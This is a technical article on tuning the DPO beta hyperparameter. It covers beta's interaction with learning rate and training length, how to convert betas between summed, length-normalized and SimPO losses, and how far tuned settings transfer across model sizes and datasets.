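The SFT checkpoint had a success rate of 51.8% and a similarity of 0.52. A higher learning rate raised success and lowered similarity, and a higher beta did the reverse. As in the simplified model, the effect of beta depended on the learning rate. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered success by 9.8 points at a learning rate of 1e-5, but by only 1.6 points at 1e-6. The success rates are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 test molecules per task and a standard error of about 2 points. The differences between betas at the two lower learning rates are therefore small enough to be sampling noise.

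The grid also contains the comparison missing from the chat plot, between runs with the same ratio of learning rate to beta. A learning rate of 5e-6 with a beta of 0.5 and a learning rate of 1e-6 with a beta of 0.1 both give a ratio of 1e-5. The first run reached 64.6% success at a similarity of 0.39, and the second reached 55.2% at 0.47. The run with the higher learning rate also had more successes and less similarity on the other four tasks, so the ratio alone didn't determine the result.

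### Are the two settings interchangeable?

Learning rate and beta can offset each other over part of the grid, but not at a constant ratio. Doubling the learning rate from 5e-6 to 1e-5 while raising beta fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, gave almost the same results. On the hardest task, the lower and higher settings had success rates of 74.4% and 72.2% and similarities of 0.35 and 0.34, respectively. On the other four tasks, success differed by at most 1.2 points and similarity by at most 0.02.

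At lower learning rates, adjusting beta no longer compensates for a change in learning rate. On every task, all three runs at 5e-6 had higher success rates than all three runs at 1e-6, so no beta in the grid offset the fivefold drop in learning rate. Beta had a tiny effect at 1e-6, which suggests that a value below 0.1 wouldn't have offset it either. A developer who wanted larger changes than the 1e-6 runs produced would need a higher learning rate or more updates.

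At similar learning rates, beta mattered more in the chat sweeps than in the molecule sweeps. Qu and colleagues more than doubled the win rate by lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 at a learning rate of 5e-7. Chat answers are usually much longer than the strings that describe molecules, so their margins can sooner grow large enough for beta to take effect.

Xiong and colleagues also plotted success against similarity and fitted a single falling curve to the points. Both settings mainly moved the model along this curve, so neither gave a clearly better trade-off. The success rate doesn't penalize a model for replacing most of the original molecule, so the most aggressive run isn't necessarily the best. A chemist who needs to keep the core intact might prefer the run with 65% success to the one with 82%.

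The loss printed in the paper omits the reference model. The paper cites the original DPO method, so this may be a simplification in the write-up, but the text doesn't make this clear. If the runs had no reference model, a higher beta still made the pairs lose influence sooner, but the margin wasn't relative to the SFT checkpoint. The grid is good evidence of how beta interacts with the learning rate, but its values aren't a guide for chat models.

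### How does training length change the best beta?

In the simplified model, S depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so tripling the epochs has the same effect as tripling the learning rate. Suppose a beta of 0.01 gives the best chat model after one epoch, with a margin of 79. After three epochs at the same settings, the margin would be about 167. If 79 is the best distance from the reference model, a developer training for three epochs would have to cut the learning rate to a third or raise beta to about 0.04.

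This helps explain why recipes with very different betas can all work. The next table multiplies each run's peak learning rate by its approximate number of updates, which gives a rough measure of how far the run could move the model.

| Run | Beta | Peak learning rate | Updates | Learning rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 3e-7 | 480 | 0.00014 |
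| Qu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 0.01 | 5e-7 | 480 | 0.00024 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 1e-6 | 480 | 0.00048 |
| Mahadik and colleagues, Qwen3 8B | 0.01 | 4e-7 | 2,000 | 0.0008 |
| Zephyr, Mistral 7B | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 6,000 | 0.003 |

The first and last rows used the same base model, with UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for DPO. Zephyr's beta was 20 times as high, and the product of its learning rate and number of updates was about 21 times as high. The close match is partly luck, since nobody reported tuning Zephyr's beta. Zephyr used smaller batches, whose noisier updates partly cancel one another, so 21 overstates the difference in how far the weights moved. Still, a beta of 0.1 had far more training to take effect in Zephyr's three epochs than in the one-epoch sweeps where other betas beat it.

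Checkpoint results also support this. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization experiments, the low-beta runs did best about a quarter of the way through the epoch, so the best beta at that point was probably lower than at the end.

The number of epochs that suits a beta also depends on the model and data. With the same beta and learning rate, Park and colleagues' HH run peaked within the first tenth of an epoch, while Zephyr did best after three epochs.

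None of this directly tests how the best beta changes between one epoch and three. The sweeps by Gorbatovski et al., Qu et al., and Mahadik et al. all stopped after one epoch. A direct test would repeat one of those sweeps with three epochs and the same learning rates.

Testing checkpoints from one long run takes less compute than training a separate model for each number of epochs, but the results can differ. Most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the end of the first epoch of a three-epoch run has trained at a higher average rate than a model from a complete one-epoch run. If the checkpoint scores badly, a developer can't be sure that one epoch is too long for that beta.

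The number of epochs can also be a misleading measure of training length. Khorasani and colleagues trained on as many HelpSteer3 pairs as Kruzhilov, but for 150 updates instead of 9,078. Even so, their DPO-trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct beat the original model in 59.4% of comparisons on 800 prompts, as scored by a reward model. A few hundred updates or fewer can be enough for a measurable gain.

They gave every method in that comparison the same 150 updates and didn't exhaustively retune the baselines. This keeps the compute for the final runs equal, but a method or a beta that would do best after 300 updates looks weaker than it is. Comparing betas at equal training time is fair only if the developer wants to know which beta is best at that length.

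### A sweep that changed two settings at once

A beta sweep can also be impossible to interpret because beta interacts with training length. In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026) used DPO to train a system that looks up insurance rules. Prior authorization is the approval an insurer requires before it covers certain medical procedures. At each step, the system either retrieves one of ten passages from the insurance policies or stops and decides the request.

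The system is a small neural network with 11 possible actions, not a language model. Its reference model is a copy of the network trained to imitate earlier retrieval strategies. The researchers compared three betas on 200 test requests.

| Beta | Training epochs | Correct decisions | Average retrieval steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 79.5% | 11.4 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 85.5% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 92.0% | 10.6 |

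They conclude that a higher beta improves accuracy because it keeps the network closer to the reference model. The difference between the first and last rows is 12.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it is probably real. But the number of epochs also rose each time beta did, so longer training could explain the whole improvement.

The longer training fits other results in the paper at least as well. In the run at a beta of 3, the share of pairs that the network ranked correctly rose from 28% to 85% over 2,000 epochs, so a network stopped after 500 epochs may simply have learned less.

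The researchers also tested a network trained only to imitate the earlier strategies, much like the reference model. It made 92% of its decisions correctly but always used the maximum of 20 retrieval steps. If the higher beta had worked by keeping the network close to its reference model, the number of steps should have risen towards 20, but it fell slightly, from 11.4 to 10.6. The reference model was trained for longer than the imitation network, so this comparison is only suggestive.

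Two more runs, at betas of 0.5 and 1 for 2,000 epochs each, would show whether beta still matters when training length is equal. A full grid of three betas and three lengths would take nine runs and would also show whether the best beta changes as training gets longer. Sharifullin and colleagues chose a beta of 3 from this sweep and reported it as their main result. They appear to have used the same 200 test requests for both steps, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

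### What a staged search can miss

Full grid searches take a lot of compute for language models. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained each configuration for three to six hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. At that rate, the 18 DPO runs for a single Llama setting took 18 to 36 days of GPU time. Many developers therefore tune one setting and then the other.

Pan and colleagues tuned their DPO baseline one setting at a time, starting with beta. Their search took 15 runs per model, while a full grid of their seven betas and five learning rates would have taken 35. Changing one setting at a time also avoids the problem in the insurance study.

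But the first stage picks betas that suit a learning rate of 6e-7. If a higher beta needs a higher learning rate to do well, the search drops it before trying it at that rate. In the simplified model, for example, the margins at a learning rate of 1e-7 are 10, 10 and 8 for betas of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, so the choice between them is mostly noise. If the search keeps 0.001 and raises the learning rate to 1e-5, the margin reaches 792, whereas 0.1 would have given 53.

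At a beta of 0.001, a smaller increase in the learning rate would also produce a margin of about 53. The two runs still wouldn't be equivalent, because a high beta concentrates training on the pairs that the model hasn't yet learned. Models with the same average margin can therefore have different strengths.

In Pan and colleagues' results, the second stage changed the learning rate for three of the four models. So 6e-7 was not the best rate for the betas they had kept, and they never tested the five betas they had dropped at the new rates. The changes were all less than twofold, so this omission may have had little effect. A much higher learning rate, such as the 1e-5 that Meta paired with a beta of 0.1, would be a stronger test of the dropped betas.

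A staged search can also work. In the molecular-design grid, judged by success rate on the hardest task, the best beta at a learning rate of 1e-6 is 0.1, and the best learning rate with that beta is 1e-5. This combination is the best of all 12 runs by that measure. The search finds it because a beta of 0.1 had the highest success rate on that task at every learning rate. If the best beta changes with the learning rate, the result can depend on which is tuned first.

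## Why do some recipes use a beta of 5 and others 0.01?

Beta multiplies the margin, so its value can be interpreted only if you know the margin's units. The developers of Olmo 3 trained their 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with a beta of 5 on about 260,000 preference pairs, and released the data as Dolci-Instruct-DPO. Mahadik and colleagues used the same dataset for their main experiments and got their best overall results with a beta of 0.01, which is 500 times smaller. But the two teams used different losses, and for answers of about 500 tokens the two betas have roughly the same effect.

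Standard DPO sums log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so the margin on a long answer can reach the hundreds. Length-normalized DPO compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. The resulting margin is usually well below 1, so beta has to be much larger to have the same effect.

### How to convert one beta into the other

Let D be the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model to the trained model, and let L be the response's length in tokens. The sigmoid in each loss then receives

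standard DPO: beta × (D of chosen − D of rejected)

length-normalized DPO: beta × (D of chosen / L of chosen − D of rejected / L of rejected)

If both responses have the same length L, the normalized margin equals the standard margin divided by L. The two losses are then identical when

normalized beta = summed beta × L

For example, if beta is 5 and the margin is averaged over tokens, a 90% preference corresponds to a margin of 2.2/5, or 0.44 per token. Over 500 tokens that adds up to 220, which is also the margin for a 90% preference if beta is 0.01 and the margin is summed over tokens.

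| Response length (tokens) | Summed beta equivalent to a normalized beta of 5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 250 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 0.001 |

Using a beta with the wrong loss can ruin a training run. With a beta of 5 in the standard loss, a total margin of 0.44 is enough to match a 90% preference. Small changes in the probabilities of a few tokens can produce that margin, so the model would barely train. With a beta of 0.01 in the normalized loss, the same match would take a margin of 220 per token, so beta would do almost nothing to limit how far the model moved.

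*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, describes the DPO objective as "inherently length-normalized", but the standard loss is not. The paper's experiments used the normalized loss, selected through a separate setting in the training code. A reader who relied on the description alone might mistakenly copy the paper's beta of 5 into the standard loss.

### Where the conversion breaks down

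No single beta for standard DPO matches a length-normalized beta across a whole dataset, because answers vary widely in length. A normalized beta of 5 acts like 0.05 on a pair of 100-token answers and like 0.005 on a pair of 1,000-token answers. Under standard DPO, the same average change per token gives the longer pair ten times the margin, so it loses influence sooner, a difference that normalization removes.

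The conversion can fail completely when the chosen and rejected responses differ in length. Suppose the chosen response has 600 tokens and the rejected one 200, and training has lowered their log-probabilities by 30 and 20. The standard margin is −30 + 20 = −10, so the model has moved in the wrong direction. Per token, the chosen response has lost 0.05 and the rejected one 0.1, so the normalized margin is +0.05. No positive beta can convert one margin into the other, because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the sign.

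The standard loss gives every token in a pair the same weight, but in this example the normalized loss gives each token of the rejected response three times the weight of each token of the chosen one.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, suggests that length normalization should intuitively reduce the bias towards long answers. Some incentive to write more remains. If a model halves its chance of stopping after each token, from 2% to 1%, then for a pair with a chosen response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 50, the standard margin rises by about 0.5 and the normalized margin by about 0.007. Multiplied by beta, both increases come to about 0.034 when the normalized loss uses a beta of 5 and the standard loss uses 0.067, the equivalent for a 75-token answer.

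The incentive remains because both responses lose the same log-probability on their final stopping token, and normalization spreads that loss over more tokens in the longer response.

### How Tulu 3 settled on 5

The Allen Institute used a beta of 0.1 before Tulu 3. The report on its first open model, *OLMo* (2024), gives the same beta, learning rate and number of epochs as Ivison and colleagues used for Tulu 2. Tulu 3 used a beta of 5, which for 500-token answers is equivalent to 0.01 on the summed scale, a tenfold reduction.

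*Tulu 3* traces length-normalized DPO to the original DPO paper but credits SimPO with finding settings that worked. The developers compared several losses on an early SFT checkpoint, training every run on UltraFeedback. They averaged each run's scores over their development benchmarks, which covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat.

| Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Average score |
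|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 57.3 |
| SimPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 1 | 51.8 |
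| SimPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 1 | 52.9 |

At a learning rate of 5e-7 for three epochs, the score rose steadily with beta until it matched the SFT checkpoint's score at a beta of 15. The lower betas probably let the model change too much, while the highest kept it from getting worse but didn't improve it. A beta of 5 scored best only after the developers cut the learning rate to 1e-7 or trained for one epoch. They didn't try a beta of 10 or 15 with one epoch, so either might have done as well as 5.

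The developers concluded that only length-normalized DPO beat the checkpoint. The table is weaker evidence for normalization itself, because they ran standard DPO only once, with a beta of 0.1 for three epochs. For responses longer than 150 tokens, that corresponds to a normalized beta above 15, the highest normalized beta they tested. A fair comparison with the winning run would have used standard DPO with a beta near 0.01 for one epoch.

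The winning run's gain of 1.6 points is probably larger than the noise between seeds. When the developers repeated SFT at the same model size with five seeds, the average scores ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. They didn't repeat the DPO runs, which may vary more.

The final recipe used a beta of 5 for one epoch in batches of 128, with a learning rate of 5e-7 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2e-7 for the 70-billion one. For the larger model, the developers varied the learning rate but not beta. On an earlier mix of preference data, a learning rate of 5e-7 scored 72.7 and 2e-7 scored 71.2. On the final mix, 5e-7 scored 71.1 and 2e-7 scored 74.4. SFT scores at this size varied by 2.6 points between seeds, so the 1.5-point difference on the earlier mix may be noise.

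Data mattered about as much as these settings. Replacing UltraFeedback with the final mix raised the average by 1.8 points for the smaller model (271,409 pairs) and 3.3 points for the larger one (334,302 pairs).

### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Later work on OLMo 2, the institute's next generation of open models, kept the same beta. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes length-normalized DPO as the OLMo setting. It trained OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint on 24,000 pairs from the official preference mix with a beta of 5. *When Data is the Algorithm* used 5 for the same checkpoint and for six other models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it used 0.5, which is equivalent to a summed beta of 0.001 on 500-token answers.

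The formula in the appendix of *Olmo 3* confirms that beta is divided by the length of each response. All three recipes in the appendix use a beta of 5, one epoch and batches of 128.

| Model | Preference pairs | Learning rate | Maximum length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7 billion | 260,000 | 1e-6 | 16,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7 billion | 150,000 | 8e-8 | 16,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion | 200,000 | 7e-8 | 8,000 |

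Performance peaked at a point that depended on the task, then fell with further training. The developers searched for that peak without varying beta, so the recipe shows that a beta of 5 can work but not that it works better than 2 or 10. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the source of Olmo 3's method for building preference pairs, also used length-normalized DPO for one epoch, but it swept beta along with the learning rate.

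The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, so their responses can run to thousands of tokens. At 5,000 tokens, a normalized beta of 5 acts like a summed beta of 0.001. The total margin can then grow very large before a pair loses influence, so how far training moves the model depends more on the learning rate. The Think recipes used fewer updates than the Instruct recipe and learning rates less than a tenth as high, so the product of the two was about a twentieth of the Instruct model's. The long responses may partly explain these lower settings, but the models and data also differed.

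### Two recipes on the same data

Mahadik and colleagues tested betas of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in their shared grid. These are equivalent to Olmo 3's length-normalized beta of 5 for answers of 500, 250 and 125 tokens, so the two teams were working in much the same range. Both trained for one epoch in batches of 128. Their learning rates are also roughly comparable, because Olmo 3's rate of 1e-6 was one of the three in the shared grid and Adam largely cancels constant factors in the gradient.

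The agreement doesn't show that either beta is the best. Olmo 3 kept beta fixed, and 0.01 was the lowest value in the other sweep. The agreement also doesn't show which loss works better, because the two teams started from different models and neither trained with the other's loss.

*GAW-PO* (2026) follows Olmo 3's Instruct recipe for the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule, but gives its DPO baseline a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 2e-6. If that baseline sums log-probabilities, as standard DPO does, its beta is equivalent to a length-normalized beta of 50 for 500-token answers, ten times Olmo 3's. The baseline may therefore be more conservative than the recipe it follows, which would make it easier for a new method to beat.

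*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* also kept Zephyr's beta, learning rate and number of epochs, although it started from a Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint. The one standard DPO run in Tulu 3's own comparison used the same three settings and scored half a point below its SFT checkpoint.

### What beta means in SimPO

SimPO also averages over tokens, so its beta is closer to the normalized scale. *SimPO* (2024) argues that DPO trains on one quantity, the change from the reference model, while the model generates text according to another, its own probabilities. SimPO therefore drops the reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes out the resulting objective, which amounts to

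loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (A of chosen − A of rejected) − gamma)

where A is a response's average log-probability per token under the trained model, and gamma is a target that the gap has to exceed.

*GAW-PO* takes a beta of 10 and a gamma/beta ratio of 0.3 from SimPO's official code. The ratio is the gap at which the sigmoid reaches one half. At a gap of 0.3 per token, the chosen response's tokens are typically about 1.35 times as likely as the rejected one's. Beta sets how quickly a pair's weight in the gradient falls beyond that point. At a gap of 0.5, the weight is 0.12 with a beta of 10, but 0.40 with a beta of 2 and the same ratio.

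For 500-token answers, a SimPO beta of 10 corresponds to a beta of 0.02 on summed log-probabilities. The two are equivalent only in how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. SimPO has no KL penalty behind its beta, so a high value doesn't hold the model near its SFT checkpoint as it does in DPO.

A beta that works for DPO can fail for SimPO. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) used a beta of 0.1 for its DPO baselines and found that SimPO collapsed with the same beta over three epochs. The researchers then returned to one epoch and a beta of 2.5, which they give as SimPO's original value. Since they changed both settings, the collapse may not be due to beta alone, but beta is a likely cause. At 0.1, even a gamma of 0.3 sets a target gap of 3 in average log-probability per token,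 which would make the chosen response's tokens about 20 times as likely as the rejected one's.

The same paper states that a larger beta generally lets the model explore more widely, which is the opposite of how beta is usually understood in DPO. This confusion may arise partly because beta plays a different role in each of the two losses.

Search ranges for the two methods can also differ more than their numbers suggest. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tuned DPO over betas from 0.01 to 0.3 and SimPO over 0.3 to 3. For 500-token answers, the SimPO range corresponds to 0.0006 to 0.006 on the summed scale, so it lies entirely below the DPO range even though both include the number 0.3. The two ranges needn't match, because SimPO has no reference model.

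### Betas in the thousands for images

Image generators are trained with even larger beta values. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually over many steps. Its probability of producing a particular image is too hard to compute, so the image version of DPO compares prediction errors instead. The loss falls when the trained model's error, relative to the reference model's, drops more on the chosen image than on the rejected one.

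Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, derive a single formula for diffusion models and for flow-matching models, a newer type that predicts a direction of movement from noise to image. In both cases, the multiplier inside the sigmoid is

beta × number of steps × a weighting factor

Training uses one sampled step at a time, so the formula multiplies that step's error by the total number of steps to approximate the sum over all steps. With 1,000 steps, the researchers give 2,500 as a typical multiplier, which corresponds to a beta of 2.5 if the weighting factor is 1. At that multiplier, a change of about 0.0009 in the difference between the squared errors is enough to match a 90% preference.

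These values have no equivalent on the language-model scale because the margin consists of squared errors instead of log-probabilities. Li and colleagues report that the large multiplier also makes updates so big and erratic that existing methods need gradient clipping and learning rates around 1e-8. They remove the multiplier from the front of the gradient and keep it inside the sigmoid, much as Kruzhilov's rescaled loss does for language models. This let them reuse the learning rate from supervised fine-tuning.

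The method scored higher than the earlier image version of DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On one set of prompts, a model trained to predict human preferences gave it a score of 0.2177, compared with 0.2119 for the earlier method and 0.2075 for the original model. The method also replaced the sigmoid with a straight line and let the reference model change during training, so we can't tell from these scores how much the rescaling contributed.

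### Published betas on one scale

The last column of the table assumes 500-token responses wherever the loss averages over tokens. For other lengths, the value is the normalized beta divided by the length.

| Recipe | Published beta | What beta multiplies | Equivalent summed beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, Tulu 2, Llama 3, *OLMo* | 0.1 | Difference in total log ratios | 0.1 |
| Best chat runs of Gorbatovski and colleagues | 0.003 to 0.01 | Difference in total log ratios | 0.003 to 0.01 |
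| Mahadik and colleagues, shared grid | 0.01 to 0.04 | Difference in total log ratios | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| *Tulu 3* | 5 | Difference in log ratios per token | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion, in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* | 5 | Difference in log ratios per token | 0.01 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion, in *When Data is the Algorithm* | 0.5 | Difference in log ratios per token | 0.001 |
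| *Olmo 3*, Instruct | 5 | Difference in log ratios per token | 0.01 |
| *Olmo 3*, Think | 5 | Difference in log ratios per token | 0.01, or 0.001 at 5,000 tokens |
| SimPO | 2.5 to 10 | Difference in log-probabilities per token, with no reference model | 0.005 to 0.02, for sharpness only |
| Image models, typical value in *Linear-DPO* | 2,500 | Difference in squared errors | None |

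## Does a beta chosen for one model or dataset work for another, and how can a good one be found?

Published betas for language models range from 0.001 to 0.1, even on a common scale. A developer who copies one assumes that it also suits a different model and dataset. Mahadik and colleagues tested this assumption by running the same nine settings, which combine three learning rates with three betas, on all five sizes of Qwen3 and on two preference datasets.

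They measured the cost of copying a setting as its regret:

regret = (best score − score of the copied setting) / (best score − worst score)

All three scores come from the new model or dataset. Suppose the best of the nine settings scores 1.2, the worst −0.8 and the copied one 0.7. The regret is then 0.5/2, or 0.25. Because regret is relative to the gap between the best and worst scores, even the maximum of 1 means only a small loss in score if all nine settings score about the same.

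### Copying between model sizes

On Dolci-Instruct-DPO, the main dataset, the models fell into two groups based on how the nine settings ranked on chat. The rankings at 0.6B and 1.7B had a correlation of 0.70, and those at 4B, 8B and 14B had correlations from 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. Every correlation between the two groups was negative, from −0.72 to −0.13, so settings that did well on the small models tended to do badly on the larger ones. Random rankings of nine items often have correlations as far from zero as 0.35, so the weakest of these correlations mean little by themselves.

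The next table shows what happened when the researchers copied one model's best setting to another size. The scores here combine all 11 benchmarks.

| Copied from | Copied to | Copied setting: learning rate, beta | Best setting at the new size | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 0.997 |
| 0.6B | 8B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 1e-6, 0.01 | 0.287 |
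| 4B | 8B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 1e-6, 0.01 | 0.222 |
| 8B | 4B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 4B | 14B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 1e-6, 0.01 | 0.784 |

Beta is 0.01 in every row, so the regret comes entirely from the learning rate. At 4B, doubling the learning rate from 2e-6 to 4e-6 changed the result from the best to almost the worst. Closeness in model size is also a poor guide to how well a setting transfers, since the setting from 0.6B did much better at 8B than at 4B.

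The paper's regret of 0.251 for copying the winning setting from 14B to 4B conflicts with its list of winners, where 14B and 8B have the same setting. That setting had a regret of only 0.028 at 4B. The two analyses may have standardized the scores differently, so the row for 14B is less certain than the others.

Beta therefore carried over between model sizes better than the learning rate did. But 0.01 was the lowest beta in the grid, so the search would have selected it for both models even if the best value were 0.008 for one and 0.002 for the other.

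Results from other model families are mixed. Mahadik and colleagues compared three pairs of Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size. The rankings were positively correlated for the smallest pair (0.67) and negatively correlated for the other two (−0.67 and −0.40). Beta was again the more stable setting, with a best overall value of 0.01 for two of the Llama models and 0.02 for the third.

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found a larger difference. It tested four betas (0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5) and three learning rates, and selected a beta of 0.01 for an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT checkpoint and 0.05 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Both models used a learning rate of 3e-7, the lowest tested, so a wider search might have changed either beta.

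### Copying between datasets

Mahadik and colleagues reran the nine settings on UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT checkpoints. The table lists the settings that performed best over all benchmarks and the regret from using each dataset's best setting on the other.

| Qwen3 size | Best on Dolci-Instruct-DPO: learning rate, beta | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
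|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other dataset. The two best settings have the same ratio of learning rate to beta, 1e-4, so keeping that ratio constant would not have helped in choosing a setting for the other dataset.

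Part of the change is probably due to the length of training. One epoch on UltraFeedback had less than a quarter as many updates as one on Dolci-Instruct-DPO. At 8B and 14B, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is 0.0020 for the Dolci winner and 0.0019 for the UltraFeedback winner, so the higher learning rate may mostly have made up for the shorter run.

Run length doesn't explain the change in the best beta as easily. The larger models did best at a beta of 0.01 on one dataset and 0.04 on the other, even though the product of learning rate and updates was similar. This suggests that the content of the data also mattered. Training on a random 60,000 pairs from Dolci-Instruct-DPO would separate the effect of run length from that of content.

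These results come from one pair of datasets, one model family and one training seed per setting. The best UltraFeedback settings, like the Dolci ones, are at the edges of the grid. All five have the highest learning rate tested, and four have the highest beta. The reversal at 8B and 14B is too large to dismiss, but the grid doesn't show where the true best settings are on either dataset.

### Why the data might change the best beta

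*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compared fixed betas on two versions of Anthropic's HH dataset. The "low gap" version is the original, in which each pair contains two answers of similar quality. The "high gap" version keeps the chosen answers but replaces every rejected one with an answer from a Pythia SFT model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained Pythia models for one epoch on each version, and GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen answers.

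On the low-gap pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the high-gap pairs, raising beta improved the win rate. Wu and colleagues explain that the similar answers in low-gap pairs carry more information, so a low beta lets the model learn more from them, but a low beta on the easy, high-gap pairs leads to overfitting.

They also mixed the two kinds of data. Ordinary DPO won about 50% of comparisons when 10% or 20% of the pairs were high-gap, 48% at 30%, and 29% at 40%. The steep drop between 30% and 40% could also be the result of one bad run. The models were small. The paper uses the result to argue against any fixed beta, so the researchers had a reason to look for a contrast.

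Easy pairs could cause overfitting if the model learns a shortcut. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied datasets in which one model writes all the chosen responses and a smaller one writes all the rejected ones. Suppose the first model uses bullet points in a share p of its answers and the second in a share q. Then a classifier that sees only the bullet points, and guesses when they don't help, picks the chosen response with accuracy

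1/2 + |p − q|/2

If 80% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones have bullet points, a rule that picks the response with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, is 75% accurate, even though bullet points have nothing to do with quality. More data doesn't reduce this bias, because the responses in every pair come from the same two sources. DPO can then widen the margin by teaching the model to write bullet points.

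Training on the original dataset, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on datasets built from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average, even though Curci and colleagues tuned beta and the learning rate. A better beta may limit the damage from a shortcut, but it probably can't make up for a poor dataset.

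Wu and colleagues' high-gap data has the same structure, since one model wrote every rejected answer. At a low beta, training keeps separating the two sources' answers, which would explain why higher values worked better on the high-gap data.

The gap between responses doesn't reliably predict the best beta for a new dataset, though. The Olmo 3 developers also paired a stronger model with a weaker one to make Dolci-Instruct-DPO. By Wu and colleagues' reasoning, such pairs should favour a higher beta, but Mahadik and colleagues got their best results on this dataset with the lowest beta they tried.

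### Loss and accuracy on held-out pairs

If neither the model's size nor its data predicts a good beta, a developer has to compare several runs. Comparing their loss on held-out pairs takes the least compute. When Mahadik and colleagues chose runs by that loss, the average regret was 0.62 on chat and only slightly lower on static benchmarks (0.50) and on all benchmarks combined (0.53).

The same loss can correspond to very different margins at different betas, so the researchers also ranked learning rates separately within each beta. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between lower loss and a higher overall score was −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.67. These figures are noisy because each beta had only a few learning rates, but they are not good evidence that the loss predicts the score, even when beta is fixed.

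Reward accuracy avoids the problem of scale because it is the share of preference pairs with a positive margin, and multiplying a margin by beta never changes its sign. In *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, Najafi and Fyshe (2025) used reward accuracy on held-out pairs to choose settings for models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. By this measure, the best beta for every model was 0.01, the smallest value they tried.

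A measure that always favours the smallest beta is of little use for choosing one. At a low beta, training pushes for longer on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, so more pairs may end up with a positive margin even if the model's answers don't improve. Mahadik and colleagues compared reward accuracy on the training pairs with the overall score within each beta. The correlation was 0.95 at 0.6B and 1.00 at 1.7B, but −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11 at the three larger model sizes.

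### Short runs and search algorithms

A better way to save compute is to stop runs early and score the answers. After 600 updates, about 30% of training, the overall rankings of the Qwen3 runs correlated with their final rankings at 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63, from the smallest model to the largest. On UltraFeedback, the chat rankings at the same stage had correlations between 0.65 and 0.85.

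Earlier checkpoints were less reliable. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 after 96 updates, about 20% of training, and rose to 0.72 after 144. Among the Llama models, the setting chosen at 20% of training was also the best at the end for 3B and 8B, but not for 1B, where the final best setting first ranked highest after 1,400 of 2,031 updates.

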